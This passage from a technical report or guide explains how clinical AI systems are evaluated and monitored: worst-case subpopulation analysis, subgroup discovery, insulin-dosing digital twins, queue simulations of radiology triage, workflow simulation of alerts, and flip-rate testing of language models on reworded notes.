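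If α = 0.25, the worst quarter of pneumonia patients consists of everyone X-rayed in bed, who are 10% of all pneumonia patients, and another 15% who stood. Its sensitivity is (10 × 70% + 15 × 92%) ÷ 25 = 83.2%. In this quarter, 40% of patients were X-rayed in bed, four times the current share. In general, no type of patient can become more than 1/α times as common as it is now.

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, write the problem as

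W_α = max E_Q[μ(Z)], over every Q for which P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′ and a ≥ α.

P is the current patient mix, Q is a subpopulation that makes up a share a of it, and Q′ is everyone else. Z stands for the attributes that define subpopulations, such as age or position during the X-ray, and μ(Z) is the expected loss for patients with those attributes. If a missed pneumonia counts as a loss of 1 and a detected one as 0, the expected loss is 0.08 for standing patients and 0.30 for those in bed. W_0.25 is then 0.168, which corresponds to the sensitivity of 83.2%.

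There is no need to try every subpopulation. The analyst can sort patients by expected loss and average the worst fraction α. In finance, this average is called conditional value at risk, and investors use it to estimate how much a portfolio would lose on its worst days. An equivalent formula is

W_α = min over η of { η + E[max(μ(Z) − η, 0)] / α }.

The best η is the expected loss at the edge of the worst fraction. Here that is 0.08, and the formula gives 0.08 + (0.10 × 0.22) ÷ 0.25 = 0.168, as before.

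The hospital can also start from its minimum sensitivity of 85% and calculate how small a subpopulation can be before the system might fall below it. Li and colleagues call this size α*, and it is about 31% in this example. The system's sensitivity is at least 85% in every larger subpopulation. A smaller α* means a more robust system.

The difficult part is finding μ(Z), because nobody observes an expected loss. The detector either finds a patient's pneumonia or misses it. If the analyst simply ranked patients by what happened, the worst quarter would contain all the missed cases (10.2% of patients) and have a sensitivity of about 59%. But those patients may have nothing in common except that the detector missed them, so there is no type of patient for the hospital to look out for. Li and colleagues instead train a second model to predict the loss:

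1. Divide the labelled cases into several parts and set one aside.
2. Train a model on the other parts to predict the loss from the attributes Z.
3. Use it to rank the patients in the part set aside, and average the predicted loss over the worst fraction α.
4. Correct this average by comparing the predicted and actual losses of the patients in that fraction.
5. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

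They applied this to 4,788 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can differ tenfold between people. Four models predicted the dose from demographic, genetic and clinical data. The simplest model, linear regression, did about as well as the others even in the worst 5% of patients. That is a reason to prefer it. But in that 5%, the models' prediction loss was as much as six times the average. The researchers chose 5% because the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up about that share.

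Their evidence that worst-case results predict later performance comes from outside medicine. Four classifiers of satellite photographs had similar accuracy (59% to 61%) on older images. Worst-case analysis favoured one of them, which was right 56% of the time on photographs taken several years later, compared with 51% to 53% for the others. The classifier with the lowest average loss fell to 51%.

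### Keeping the worst case realistic

The worst subpopulation may combine changes that would never happen together. Ordering more blood tests, for example, does not make a hospital's patients older. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) lets the analyst choose which variables may change and which must keep their present distribution. The fixed variables define types of patient. The method predicts the model's loss from both sets of variables, then selects the fraction α of each type with the highest predicted loss. Because it takes the same fraction of every type, the mix of types stays the same. The resulting curve shows the model's accuracy in the worst fraction for each value of α, and the analyst can examine the patients in that fraction to see what they have in common.

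They tested this on a model for diagnosing sepsis, using data from 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital, with 10,000 patients held out for the analysis. They let the ordering of a laboratory test vary but kept the patients' demographics and the rate of sepsis fixed. Doctors at this hospital ordered the test for 11% of patients, compared with 23% at a second hospital in the same network. In the worst 39% of the first hospital's patients, the ordering rate was also 23%. The model's estimated accuracy in that subset was close to its actual accuracy at the second hospital.

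This is the most direct evidence here that reweighting can anticipate a real change in a clinical model's performance, but it comes from a single pair of hospitals. The researchers also used the second hospital's ordering rate to choose which point on the curve to compare. Only 2.1% of patients had sepsis, so a model that never flagged anyone would be about 98% accurate, which makes the accuracy curve a poor guide to missed cases. Li and colleagues also argue that the method's proof contains an error and that its estimator does not remove bias as intended, which would make the estimator's confidence intervals less trustworthy.

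In the smaller worst-case subsets, having a test was a weaker sign of sepsis. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria conclude that the model would do worse in hospitals that test patients widely rather than selectively, although doubling the test-ordering rate caused only a small decline in performance.

Even with some variables fixed, the worst-case patient mix may be absurd. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) shows this with a simulated hospital where doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. A diagnostic model trained there treats a test order as a sign of disease. Since 27% of healthy patients were tested and 27% of sick patients were not, the worst 20% of each group can consist entirely of these patients, but no hospital would test all its healthy patients and none of its sick ones.

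In their alternative, the analyst describes the change with a formula and limits its size. For the testing example, the formula adds δ₀ to the log-odds that a healthy patient is tested and δ₁ to the log-odds that a sick patient is tested. (The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) Setting δ₀ to 1 raises the share of healthy patients tested from 27% to 50%. To imitate this, the analyst counts each tested healthy patient as about 1.86 patients and each untested one as 0.68.

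Larger changes give a few patients enormous weights, which makes the estimate unreliable. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss L by a curve around the present patient mix,

L(δ) ≈ L(0) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g and H hold the slopes and curvatures, estimated from the existing cases. A standard algorithm then finds the worst δ within the limits. The output is a predicted loss and a description of the change that would cause it. In the simulated hospital, a small rise in testing slightly improved the model's performance, a large rise worsened it, and a fall did more harm than a rise of the same size.

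They have not shown that the method works on real patients. Their main experiment used generated photographs of faces. The worst change the method found lowered a classifier's accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%, close to the 86.3% the method had predicted. They also warn that if the analyst leaves out a change that later happens, the result will be too optimistic.

A hospital that knows where it wants to use a model may not need a worst-case estimate. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses records from more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions in the United States to estimate how a model trained at one hospital would perform at others with different patients. The method also allows for missing outcomes, a common problem after release. In one experiment, the researchers simulated the outcomes so they could compare the estimates with the true error.

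### Searching for weak subgroups

A worst-case subset usually mixes several kinds of patients, and hospital staff need to know who they are. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA developed a tool called AFISP to describe them. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it on a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate outside intensive care. They had built the model themselves, along the lines of one already in use. They gave AFISP the model's predictions for 60,998 hospital stays, a measure of performance and 91 features of the patients and their admissions, such as age, other diseases and where the patients had been admitted from.

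The tool first found the patients on whom the model performed worst, in subsets of different sizes. The AUC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 in the worst 5%. The researchers set the minimum acceptable AUC at 0.944, which was the AUC of a second model that stood in for an existing product. Performance fell below this minimum in the worst 10% of patients. A rule-learning algorithm then looked for combinations of up to three features that distinguished this 10% from everyone else. The tool kept only the groups whose AUC was significantly below the minimum after correcting for the number of groups tested.

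This left 13 subgroups. The AUC was lowest, at 0.81, in 562 patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. It was 0.83 in 306 patients with sepsis and acute respiratory failure, and 0.93 in 3,035 patients transferred from nursing homes. Nine of the 13 groups involved a combination of features, so checking one feature at a time would have missed them. The weakness in the worst group seemed fixable, because when the researchers retrained the model with more patients from that group, its AUC rose there and in the whole population.

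An older tool, SliceFinder, checked all 34,716 groups defined by one or two features and found 748 weak ones, including all 13 from AFISP. Many of the 748 overlapped heavily. In simulations with one planted weak group, SliceFinder found it 95% of the time and AFISP 83%, but AFISP was much faster when there were many features. Searching as many groups as SliceFinder did requires strict statistical correction, because testing 34,716 groups at the usual 5% level would make about 1,700 look weak by chance even if the model worked equally well for everyone.

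Both tools need recorded features, and a hospital may not have recorded the one that matters. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) group the images instead. They trained a model to detect enlarged hearts, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. Another network, trained on ordinary photographs and captions, turned each X-ray into a list of numbers. A clustering algorithm then grouped X-rays with similar numbers and similar scores from the detector. This step needs no labels, so a hospital could group new X-rays as they arrive, though it would need labels to measure accuracy in each group.

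The algorithm found 15 groups, and the detector's accuracy in them ranged from 0.61 to 0.92. Accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups based on recorded information such as age, sex and race. Sensitivity varied more, from 0.10 to 0.98 in the discovered groups and from 0.39 to 0.60 in the groups based on recorded information. The detector found only about 10% of enlarged hearts in a group associated with men with a high body mass index.

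Part of this contrast comes from the method. Because the algorithm used the detector's scores, it could put nearly all the X-rays with high scores in one group. The detector flags almost everyone in such a group, so sensitivity will be near 1 and specificity near 0 however good the detector is. The least accurate group fits this pattern, with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.02. The groups also changed when the researchers switched to a network trained on biomedical images. The performance gaps were similar, but the algorithm found a group of older patients with low sensitivity and no longer found the link with body mass index.

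The detector's performance in some groups had no clear explanation. Two groups had similar recorded characteristics, yet the detector's sensitivity differed between them by 24 percentage points. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that specialists search the images in such groups for a shared, unrecorded feature. The researchers noticed many pacemakers in another weak group. They retrained the detector to do better on that group, and its balanced accuracy on X-rays with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. The test included only 200 such X-rays, so chance could explain the gain.

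### Turning the results into a watch list

A hospital can use the results to identify which variables to monitor and how far each can move before performance becomes unacceptable. Methods for doing this in routine care have only been proposed, so the following figures are again for the example hospital.

Overall sensitivity falls to the 85% minimum when patients X-rayed in bed make up 32% of those with pneumonia, compared with 10% now. That share goes on the watch list, and staff can estimate it without waiting for labels by tracking the percentage of all X-rayed patients who were X-rayed in bed, provided pneumonia is about as common in those patients as in the rest.

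Prevalence also belongs on the list. If radiologists want at least a third of flags to be correct, prevalence must stay above about 5.3%. At that level the system would flag 14% of patients, down from 18% in winter, so a fall in the share of patients flagged is a possible warning. But the share would also fall to 14% if prevalence stayed at 10% and sensitivity dropped to 50%. Staff would need some labels to tell a harmless seasonal drop in prevalence from a dangerous loss of sensitivity.

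Reweighting assumes that the system works as well within each group as it did before. A new scanner could lower sensitivity in every group while the patient mix stayed the same. The list should therefore include performance within the weak groups as well as their size, and the hospital needs to collect enough labels from those groups to measure that performance.

When a model performs poorly on a group of patients, Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending those patients to a specialist straight away and monitoring the group separately, even if nobody can yet explain the problem. Further steps depend on the cause. If it is a disease-related characteristic such as age, the manufacturer might recalibrate the model for that group. If the cause is how staff took the X-ray, a second image may help. If the model is relying on something irrelevant, such as a pacemaker, the manufacturer may need to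 retrain it. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues propose running AFISP again as data arrive from hospitals using a model, because new groups may appear and existing ones may become large enough to measure.

### Rare and missing patients

The limits on a watch list can be very uncertain. The example hospital's reference set has 200 patients with pneumonia, of whom 20 were X-rayed in bed. If the detector found 14 of those 20, its sensitivity in that group would be 70%, with a 95% interval from about 48% to 85%. If the true figure were 48%, overall sensitivity would fall below the minimum once 16% of pneumonia patients were X-rayed in bed, but if it were 85%, overall sensitivity would stay above the minimum whatever the mix.

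An audit can also miss a serious problem in a small group. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that an audit may find nothing significant because the groups do not differ, because the analyst examined the wrong features, or because a group was too small for the test to detect a difference. They recommend comparing each gap with the smallest gap the data could have revealed. In their simulations of 16 diseases, this comparison predicted which gaps would reach significance better than the size of the gap alone. For sensitivity, the relevant group size is the number of patients who have the disease, which may be far smaller than the group's total.

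Low performance in a group may also reflect how hard its cases are. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) notes that the best achievable result can differ between groups, which complicates any definition of the worst case. None of the training methods it tested consistently performed better in the worst group than ordinary training on all patients.

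Reweighting cannot help if a group is absent from the data. This problem came up in the AI Airlock, a programme in which the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) works with manufacturers on difficult regulatory questions. One product in the programme was DeepX AI's Dermosight, which helps clinicians decide which skin lesions seen in pharmacies might be cancer. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports that participants at a February 2026 workshop were concerned that UK datasets contain too few patients with darker skin. A model trained mostly on lighter skin may work less well for these patients, and overall accuracy may not show it. The concern was not based on a measured fault in Dermosight.

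Suppose a test set for such a tool has 100 melanomas, two of them in patients with darker skin. To estimate sensitivity in an area where these patients account for 20% of melanomas, an analyst would count each of the two as ten patients. If the tool missed one of those two melanomas, the estimate would fall by 10 percentage points. If the set had no such patients, the analyst would have nothing to reweight. A worst-case search can only select from patients in the set, so the tool could appear robust because the patients most at risk were never tested.

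The workshop report says that training a model to work reliably across demographic groups may take ten times as much data as the UK has. The manufacturer could restrict the tool to patients for whom it has enough evidence, but this would exclude people the data already underrepresent. It could also use data from abroad. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), the DeepX case was meant to explore, among other questions, whether such data can support post-market surveillance in the UK. An analyst could reweight foreign patients to match the ages and types of lesion seen in UK pharmacies. But Dermosight uses specialist imaging hardware, so photographs taken elsewhere with other cameras may differ in more than skin tone. Generated images are another option, though workshop participants warned that they could amplify bias.

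Regulators have not yet established whether they will accept foreign or synthetic data for this purpose. DeepX suggested that a predetermined change control plan could set out how the company would correct a gap in performance as more data became available. Participants supported plans that allow retraining to close such gaps, as long as performance stays within agreed limits and the tool's intended purpose does not change.

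## Simulating patients over time and hospital workflow

The tests described so far treat each case separately. The pneumonia detector's score for one X-ray doesn't change the next X-ray, but some AI systems do affect later cases. Software that controls an insulin pump affects its next glucose reading, and software that moves one scan up a radiologist's list makes other patients wait longer. To test such systems, researchers simulate what follows from each output, either in a patient's body or in a hospital department.

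### A simulator for type 1 diabetes

Type 1 diabetes damages the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Many people with the disease use automated insulin delivery, in which a sensor measures glucose every few minutes and an algorithm tells a pump how much insulin to give. Suppose a pump's records show a glucose level of 190 mg/dL at 2 pm, a dose of 1 unit, and a level of 150 an hour later, but a new version of the algorithm would have given 2 units. The records don't show what the glucose level would have been after 2 units, and the new version's next dose depends on that level. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* explains that testing parts of the software one at a time also cannot show how the whole algorithm interacts with a patient's metabolism.

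The most widely used simulator for this purpose is UVA/Padova, from the Universities of Virginia and Padova. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* describes its four parts: a virtual patient, a sensor that makes measurement errors, the dosing algorithm under test, and a pump model that accounts for the time insulin takes to be absorbed from under the skin. The algorithm can be a conventional control program or a machine-learning model.

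The virtual patient is a compartment model, which tracks how much of a substance is in each of several connected pools. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, a 2026 review, UVA/Padova has compartments for glucose, the stomach and the gut, linked to a model of insulin. In simplified form, the glucose in the blood, G, changes at the rate

dG/dt = R + P − U − E,

where R is glucose arriving from meals, P is glucose released by the liver, U is glucose used by the body's tissues and E is glucose lost in urine. Insulin lowers P and raises U, but only after a delay. A dosing algorithm that ignores the delay may keep adding insulin while earlier doses have yet to act, and glucose then falls too low.

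Virtual patients differ in parameters such as how strongly their tissues respond to insulin. The first version of the simulator, released in 2008, had 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Its developers drew each patient's parameters from a joint distribution, as *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* describes. A joint distribution specifies which values tend to occur together, so the virtual patients should have combinations found in real people.

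The 2008 and 2013 versions left out changes in insulin sensitivity during the day and the dawn phenomenon, an early-morning rise in glucose, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, another 2026 review. The same meal therefore had the same effect at breakfast and at dinner, and an algorithm that gave too little insulin at dawn could have passed every test. A 2017 version added both effects, and its simulated daily glucose patterns closely matched real sensor data. But people may still use older versions. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* used a commercial release without daily variation and acknowledged that this could limit its results for several meals in a row.

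### Fitting a digital twin and replaying a new algorithm

A digital twin is a virtual patient fitted to one person's data. With it, a manufacturer could test an update to a dosing algorithm as follows:

1. Collect a few weeks of the person's sensor readings, insulin doses and meals.
2. Find parameters θ with which the simulator, given the same meals and doses, produces glucose levels close to the recorded ones.
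3. Run the old algorithm on the twin and check that its doses and the resulting glucose levels resemble the records.
4. Run the new algorithm with the same meals and the same sensor errors. Each new dose changes the twin's glucose, which changes the next reading and the next dose.
5. Compare how long glucose was too low or too high under each version.

One way to do step 2 is to choose the θ that minimises

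Σ (g_t − ĝ_t(θ))² / σ² − 2 log p(θ),

where g_t is the recorded glucose at time t, ĝ_t(θ) is the simulated value, σ is the typical size of the error and p(θ) is how common those parameters are in the population. The second term keeps the software from choosing very unusual parameters just to match a few noisy readings. As new readings arrive, the software can update θ.

A close fit does not guarantee that the twin will respond correctly to a different dose. Suppose a patient always takes 1 unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate. In one twin, each gram raises glucose by 4 mg/dL and each unit lowers it by 40. In another, the figures are 3 and 30. If the patient starts at 140, eats 60 grams and takes the usual 6 units, both twins end at 140, so the patient's records cannot show which is right. If a new algorithm gives 8 units instead, the first twin falls to 60, which is dangerously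 low, and the second to 80, which is safe. (This ignores the timing of the meal and the insulin.)

Twins based on neural networks can have the same problem, because developers often train them only to forecast glucose. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, published in October 2026, proposes checking whether such twins respond plausibly to changes in insulin and carbohydrate before anyone uses them to test treatments. A manufacturer could also find weeks when a patient's pump settings changed and check whether a twin fitted to earlier data predicts what happened.

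The simulation also includes patients' behaviour. People often misjudge how much carbohydrate a meal contains, and an algorithm tested only with perfect estimates may look safer than it is. *Assessing Carbohydrate Counting Accuracy* describes a study that used UVA/Padova to vary only the size of these mistakes, which would be difficult with real patients.

### What trials of digital twins have found

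The University of Virginia's *CDT researchers find the future of diabetes management isn't automation* (2026) describes a six-month trial with 72 people who already used automated insulin delivery. Each participant could try out changes, such as a different overnight insulin rate, on a digital twin before making them. The system also used the twin to adjust each person's treatment settings every two weeks. Participants' average HbA1c, a measure of blood glucose over about three months, fell from 6.8% to 6.6%. The share of time they spent in the target glucose range rose from 72% to 77%, according to the University of Virginia's *Center for Diabetes Technology researchers highlight human-machine collaboration for diabetes management*. People using automated insulin delivery often plateau at 70–75%. Participants received both the automatic adjustments and the simulator, so these figures do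 not show how much each contributed.

A 2025 trial, *A digital twin enhanced decision support system*, tested a dose calculator assisted by simulation. After four weeks, the group using it spent 7% more time in the target glucose range than the control group and had low glucose about a third as often (a rate ratio of 0.31). These improvements came despite fairly large errors in the digital twins' forecasts, which were off by an average of 19.2% after 60 minutes and by more after longer periods. With an error of that size, a twin could predict 69 mg/dL for a patient heading for 85 and falsely warn of low glucose. Most of the errors were of a kind that posed little or no risk to the patient.

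Evidence for type 2 diabetes is thinner. *Human-in-the-loop AI predictive digital twin to extend virtual precision diabetes care* (2026) describes a neural-network twin that researchers retrained every week on participants' food logs, weight, activity and glucose readings. In the randomised comparison, 10 of the 19 participants received daily advice from the system. Those 10 tended to walk more and follow their diets better, but the trial was too small to show whether the advice worked. *Digital Twin Applications in Diabetes Management*, a June 2026 review, covers 28 studies, of which 17 reported better glucose control.

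These three trials show that researchers can keep twins up to date during care, but they tested twins as a way to improve treatment. None tested using a group of recently fitted twins to check each software update before it reaches patients.

In 2008, the FDA accepted UVA/Padova for a narrower purpose, replacing animal trials when testing closed-loop insulin algorithms before human studies. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* says the FDA accepts it as a substitute for preclinical trials of certain insulin treatments, and gives artificial pancreases, modified insulins and glucose sensors as examples. Preclinical evidence helps a company justify a trial in people but does not replace that trial. The FDA's acceptance also does not cover monitoring a pump after its release.

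### A queue for one radiologist

The example hospital's pneumonia detector also affects other patients, because radiologists look first at the X-rays it flags. Suppose one radiologist reads all the scans in a department. They arrive at random, at an average rate of λ = 8 an hour, and the radiologist can read μ = 10 an hour. The average reading time is therefore 6 minutes, and the radiologist is busy ρ = 8/10 = 80% of the time. Without AI, the radiologist reads scans in order of arrival, and the average wait before reading starts is

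ρ / (μ − λ) = 0.8 / 2 = 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes.

A queue forms even though the radiologist can read scans faster than they arrive, because scans sometimes come in bunches and some take much longer than 6 minutes to read.

Now suppose an AI tool flags 10% of scans, which go to the front of the queue. The radiologist finishes the scan in hand before turning to a flagged one. Flagged and unflagged scans take equally long to read on average. Let ρ_f be the share of the radiologist's time spent on flagged scans, here 0.08. The average waits are

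flagged: R / (1 − ρ_f)

unflagged: R / ((1 − ρ_f)(1 − ρ)),

where R is the average time left on the scan in hand when another arrives. The usual model of random reading times gives R = 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 minutes. Flagged scans therefore wait about 5 minutes and the others about 26. These are a special case of formulas that Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, give for several levels of priority.

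If more false alarms raise the share of flagged scans to 40%, ρ_f becomes 0.32. Flagged scans then wait 7 minutes and the others 35. The average over all scans is still 24 minutes, because the tool only changes the order in which the radiologist reads them.

If the tool misses a patient's disease, that patient waits with the unflagged group. The wait is 2 minutes longer than with no AI if the tool flags 10% of scans, and 11 minutes longer if it flags 40%. The average wait for all patients with the disease can obscure this delay. With a sensitivity of 90% and 40% of scans flagged, that average is 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 35, or about 10 minutes. This is much shorter than the 24 minutes with no AI, although one in ten of these patients waits longer.

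### The FDA's queue simulator

Waiting times are difficult to calculate with formulas when a department has several radiologists, emergencies and different reading times. Researchers at the FDA therefore built a simulator called QuCAD, described in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023). The user enters the rate at which scans arrive, the number of radiologists, their reading speeds, the prevalence of the disease, and the tool's sensitivity and specificity. The software then generates scans one by one, randomly setting whether each patient has the disease and whether the tool flags the scan. It puts each scan in two queues, one with AI and one without, and compares the waits. Each scan takes the same time to read in both queues, so any difference comes from the reordering.

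In one example, a tool with 95% sensitivity and 88% specificity saved patients with the disease an average of about 36 minutes when a single radiologist was busy 80% of the time and took 10 minutes to read a scan. The benefit was smaller in quieter departments, where few patients had to wait.

AI tools can delay care for patients with urgent conditions the tools aren't designed to detect. Mastrianni and colleagues extended the simulator to departments with several AI tools and named the new version multi-QuCAD. They simulated a radiologist reading brain scans from patients with a blocked large artery, subdural bleeding or subarachnoid bleeding. One tool was designed to detect blocked arteries and another subdural bleeding, with accuracy set to the average for similar FDA-cleared products. Patients with those two conditions waited less. Patients with subarachnoid bleeding, which neither tool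 was designed to detect, waited much longer, although the researchers had ranked their condition as more urgent than subdural bleeding.

The effect depended on the tool's threshold. When only the blocked-artery tool was in use, with a false-positive rate of about 20%, the average wait for patients with subdural bleeding increased by less than 15 minutes. As the false-positive rate rose further, the increase grew to about 50 minutes. A study that measured only the patients the tool was meant to help would have missed this delay.

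The simulated changes in waiting time were mostly within 10% of those calculated from the formulas. This shows that the software calculates correctly, but the formulas and the simulation share many assumptions, so both could be wrong about a real department. Mastrianni and colleagues say that nobody has yet confirmed the version for several tools with clinical data. The FDA provides it in its *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, but warns companies in its *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog* that it has not evaluated whether its tools are suitable for any specific use.

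### Checking the predictions in a real hospital

In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) tested the single-tool version of QuCAD with hospital data. They studied 11,252 chest scans taken at a Chicago medical centre before and after it introduced a tool for finding blood clots in the lungs. They used 527,234 timestamped records to estimate how often scans arrived and how long residents took to read them, then compared QuCAD's predictions with the actual change in time to a first report for patients with clots.

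| Period | Predicted saving | Observed saving (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 29.6 minutes | 22.2 minutes (5.9 to 38.6) |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 2.1 minutes | 2.8 minutes (−11.1 to 16.7) |

The simulator correctly predicted a large benefit in working hours and almost none at other times. The benefit differed because radiologists were busier in working hours. Scans arrived every 2.17 minutes on average in working hours and every 3.19 minutes outside them. At the measured reading times, three radiologists would have been busy about 95% of the time in working hours and 64% otherwise.

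The test was less demanding than the close match suggests, because the observed savings are uncertain enough to agree with a wide range of predictions. The records did not show how many radiologists were available, so the researchers tried two to five and compared the results for three with the real savings. Radiologists at the centre said there were usually three or four. With four, the predicted saving in working hours was close to zero, which would not have matched. The researchers also had to exclude 5,327 scans because staff had entered a completion time later than the report. The 29 months with AI began around December 2019, so they largely coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic, which may itself have changed the workload.

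### Alerts that nobody has time to answer

A queue simulator assumes that a radiologist eventually reads every scan, but staff may never act on an alert. APLUS ML is a software library that simulates what happens to patients after a model makes a prediction. The user describes care as a series of states, such as "alert sent", "test ordered" and "specialist visit", with rules or probabilities for moving between them. Patients share resources, such as appointments, which run out and are replenished. Each outcome has a value, so the user can compare the total benefit with and without the model.

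APLUS ML's *Tutorial (PAD)* applies this to peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the limbs. It uses past data from 4,452 patients and simulates 500 days at a clinic with about 35 visits a day. In one version, the model sends an alert to the patient's doctor. The initial settings assume that doctors read 80% of alerts and order a blood-pressure test for 95% of those patients, and that 80% of patients referred to a specialist can arrange a visit. Of the flagged patients whose test would show they need a specialist, 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.8, or 61%, get as far as seeking an appointment. However accurate the model is, that figure drops to 15% if doctors read only 20% of alerts.

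The specialist sees two patients a day, three days a week, which provides six appointments for about 245 weekly visits. Patients who cannot get an appointment within 30 days give up and go untreated. If ten patients a week need one, about four of them will eventually go untreated, and a model that finds more patients will only lengthen the queue.

In another version, nurses review all the day's predictions and decide whom to test. Suppose they have time to test 5 patients a day, and the model flags 10, of whom 4 have the disease. If the nurses choose at random among the flagged patients, they test 2 patients with the disease on average. If a change in the model's calibration doubles the number of flags to 20, with the same 4 among them, they test only 1 on average. Sensitivity has not changed, but half as many patients benefit. Testing the flagged patients with the highest scores would reduce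 this loss if patients with the disease still score higher than the rest. It would also make the result depend more on how well the model ranks patients.

Treating more people is not always better. In the tutorial, medication raises the value of a year with moderate disease from 0.85 to 0.90 of a healthy year, but lowers the value of a healthy person's year from 1 to 0.95. Treating one healthy person by mistake therefore cancels the benefit of treating one person with moderate disease.

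### Keeping a workflow simulation up to date

Hospitals have mainly used these simulations, if at all, to decide whether to introduce a tool. For example, *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, a 2026 study protocol, describes a plan to use APLUS before committing significant resources to a new model. Running a simulation repeatedly after a tool goes into use remains a proposal, but hospital records already contain much of the necessary data.

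Each month, staff could use timestamps to update the arrival rate, reading times, share of scans flagged and number of radiologists on duty, separately for day and night. They would still need labels to update the disease's prevalence and the tool's sensitivity. They could then predict the next month's waits for flagged and unflagged scans and compare these with the actual waits. If they compared the simulation only with the month used to set its parameters, it might match because they had adjusted it to fit that month.

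In a busy department, a slight drop in reading speed can make waits much longer. Suppose a new scanner produces more images per patient, so the radiologist in the earlier example can read only 9 scans an hour instead of 10. The average wait rises from 24 to 53 minutes. With 10% of scans flagged, unflagged patients now wait about 59 minutes instead of 26. A patient whose condition the AI tool misses is therefore in more danger than before, even though the tool's accuracy has not changed. Updating the simulation would reveal this added danger, which monitoring the tool's sensitivity would not detect.

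*Simulation as a tool to model potential workflow enhancements*, a review of radiotherapy simulations, says that decision-makers can trust a model to predict the effects of changes if its performance indicators match those of the real system. A match may not be enough if the indicator is an average. In the example, the average wait over all scans is 24 minutes whether the tool flags 10% or 40% of them, so a simulation that flags the wrong share would still match the real average. Separate averages for flagged and unflagged scans would reveal the mistake.

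Reading times are also hard to update. The Chicago hospital's records showed when a radiologist closed a scan but not when they opened it, so Thompson and colleagues used the time between consecutive closures. This works only if the radiologist does no other tasks between scans. The team also used reading times from before the tool was introduced, because the simulator assumes that AI does not change how long a scan takes to read. Those data become outdated, but newer data include any effect of the tool.

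Staff may also not respond to the tool as the simulation assumes. If the radiologist in the example interrupted the current scan for every flagged one, the average wait for flagged scans would be about half a minute instead of 5 minutes. Health Imaging reports that at a Texas hospital that used AI to find bleeding in the brain, pop-up alerts had no effect on waiting times, but moving flagged scans up the radiologists' lists cut the wait from 15.75 to 12.01 minutes. A simulation in which radiologists acted on every pop-up would have wrongly predicted that the alerts would shorten waits.

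The APLUS tutorial also assumes that doctors ignore alerts at random. In practice, they may ignore more of them on busy days, or pay less attention after many false alarms. A hospital can check by recording how often doctors open an alert and order the test, and how those rates vary with workload and recent false alarms. If the simulation uses only the average rates, its results may look acceptable for the month as a whole but be much too optimistic for the busiest days.

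## Testing clinical language models

The pneumonia detector accepts only chest X-rays and returns a score. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, accepts any text, and in some cases images, and writes text in reply. Hospitals have begun using these models to summarise records, draft reports and answer doctors' questions.

People can describe the same illness in many ways, so no fixed set of questions can cover every input a model will receive in use. The model also usually chooses each word or part of a word with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Manufacturers often rent the underlying model from a supplier, who can replace it with a new version.

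Exam questions now reveal little about these weaknesses. In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026), the model GPT-6 Luna Decisions scored 98% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Testers therefore change the questions, remove information or make the model collect it from a simulated patient.

### Counting changed answers

Suppose the example hospital's emergency department uses a language model that reads the nurse's note on each new patient and answers whether a doctor should see the patient within an hour. Testers take 1,000 past notes and reword each one without changing its medical meaning. "Short of breath for three days" might become "three days of trouble breathing". The flip rate is the share of answers that change when the meaning has not:

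flip rate = cases whose answer changes ÷ all cases tested.

If rewording 1,000 notes changes 110 of the model's answers, the flip rate is 11%. Some answers would have changed anyway, so the testers also run the original notes a second time. If 4% of answers change on this rerun, about 7 of the 11 percentage points are due to the rewording. The 95% interval for that difference is about 5 to 9 points, or about 2 to 12 with only 200 notes.

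*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends testing a locked version of the model, repeating each case and keeping the settings fixed. One setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Setting it to zero makes reruns more alike, but the results may not apply to a product that runs at a higher temperature.

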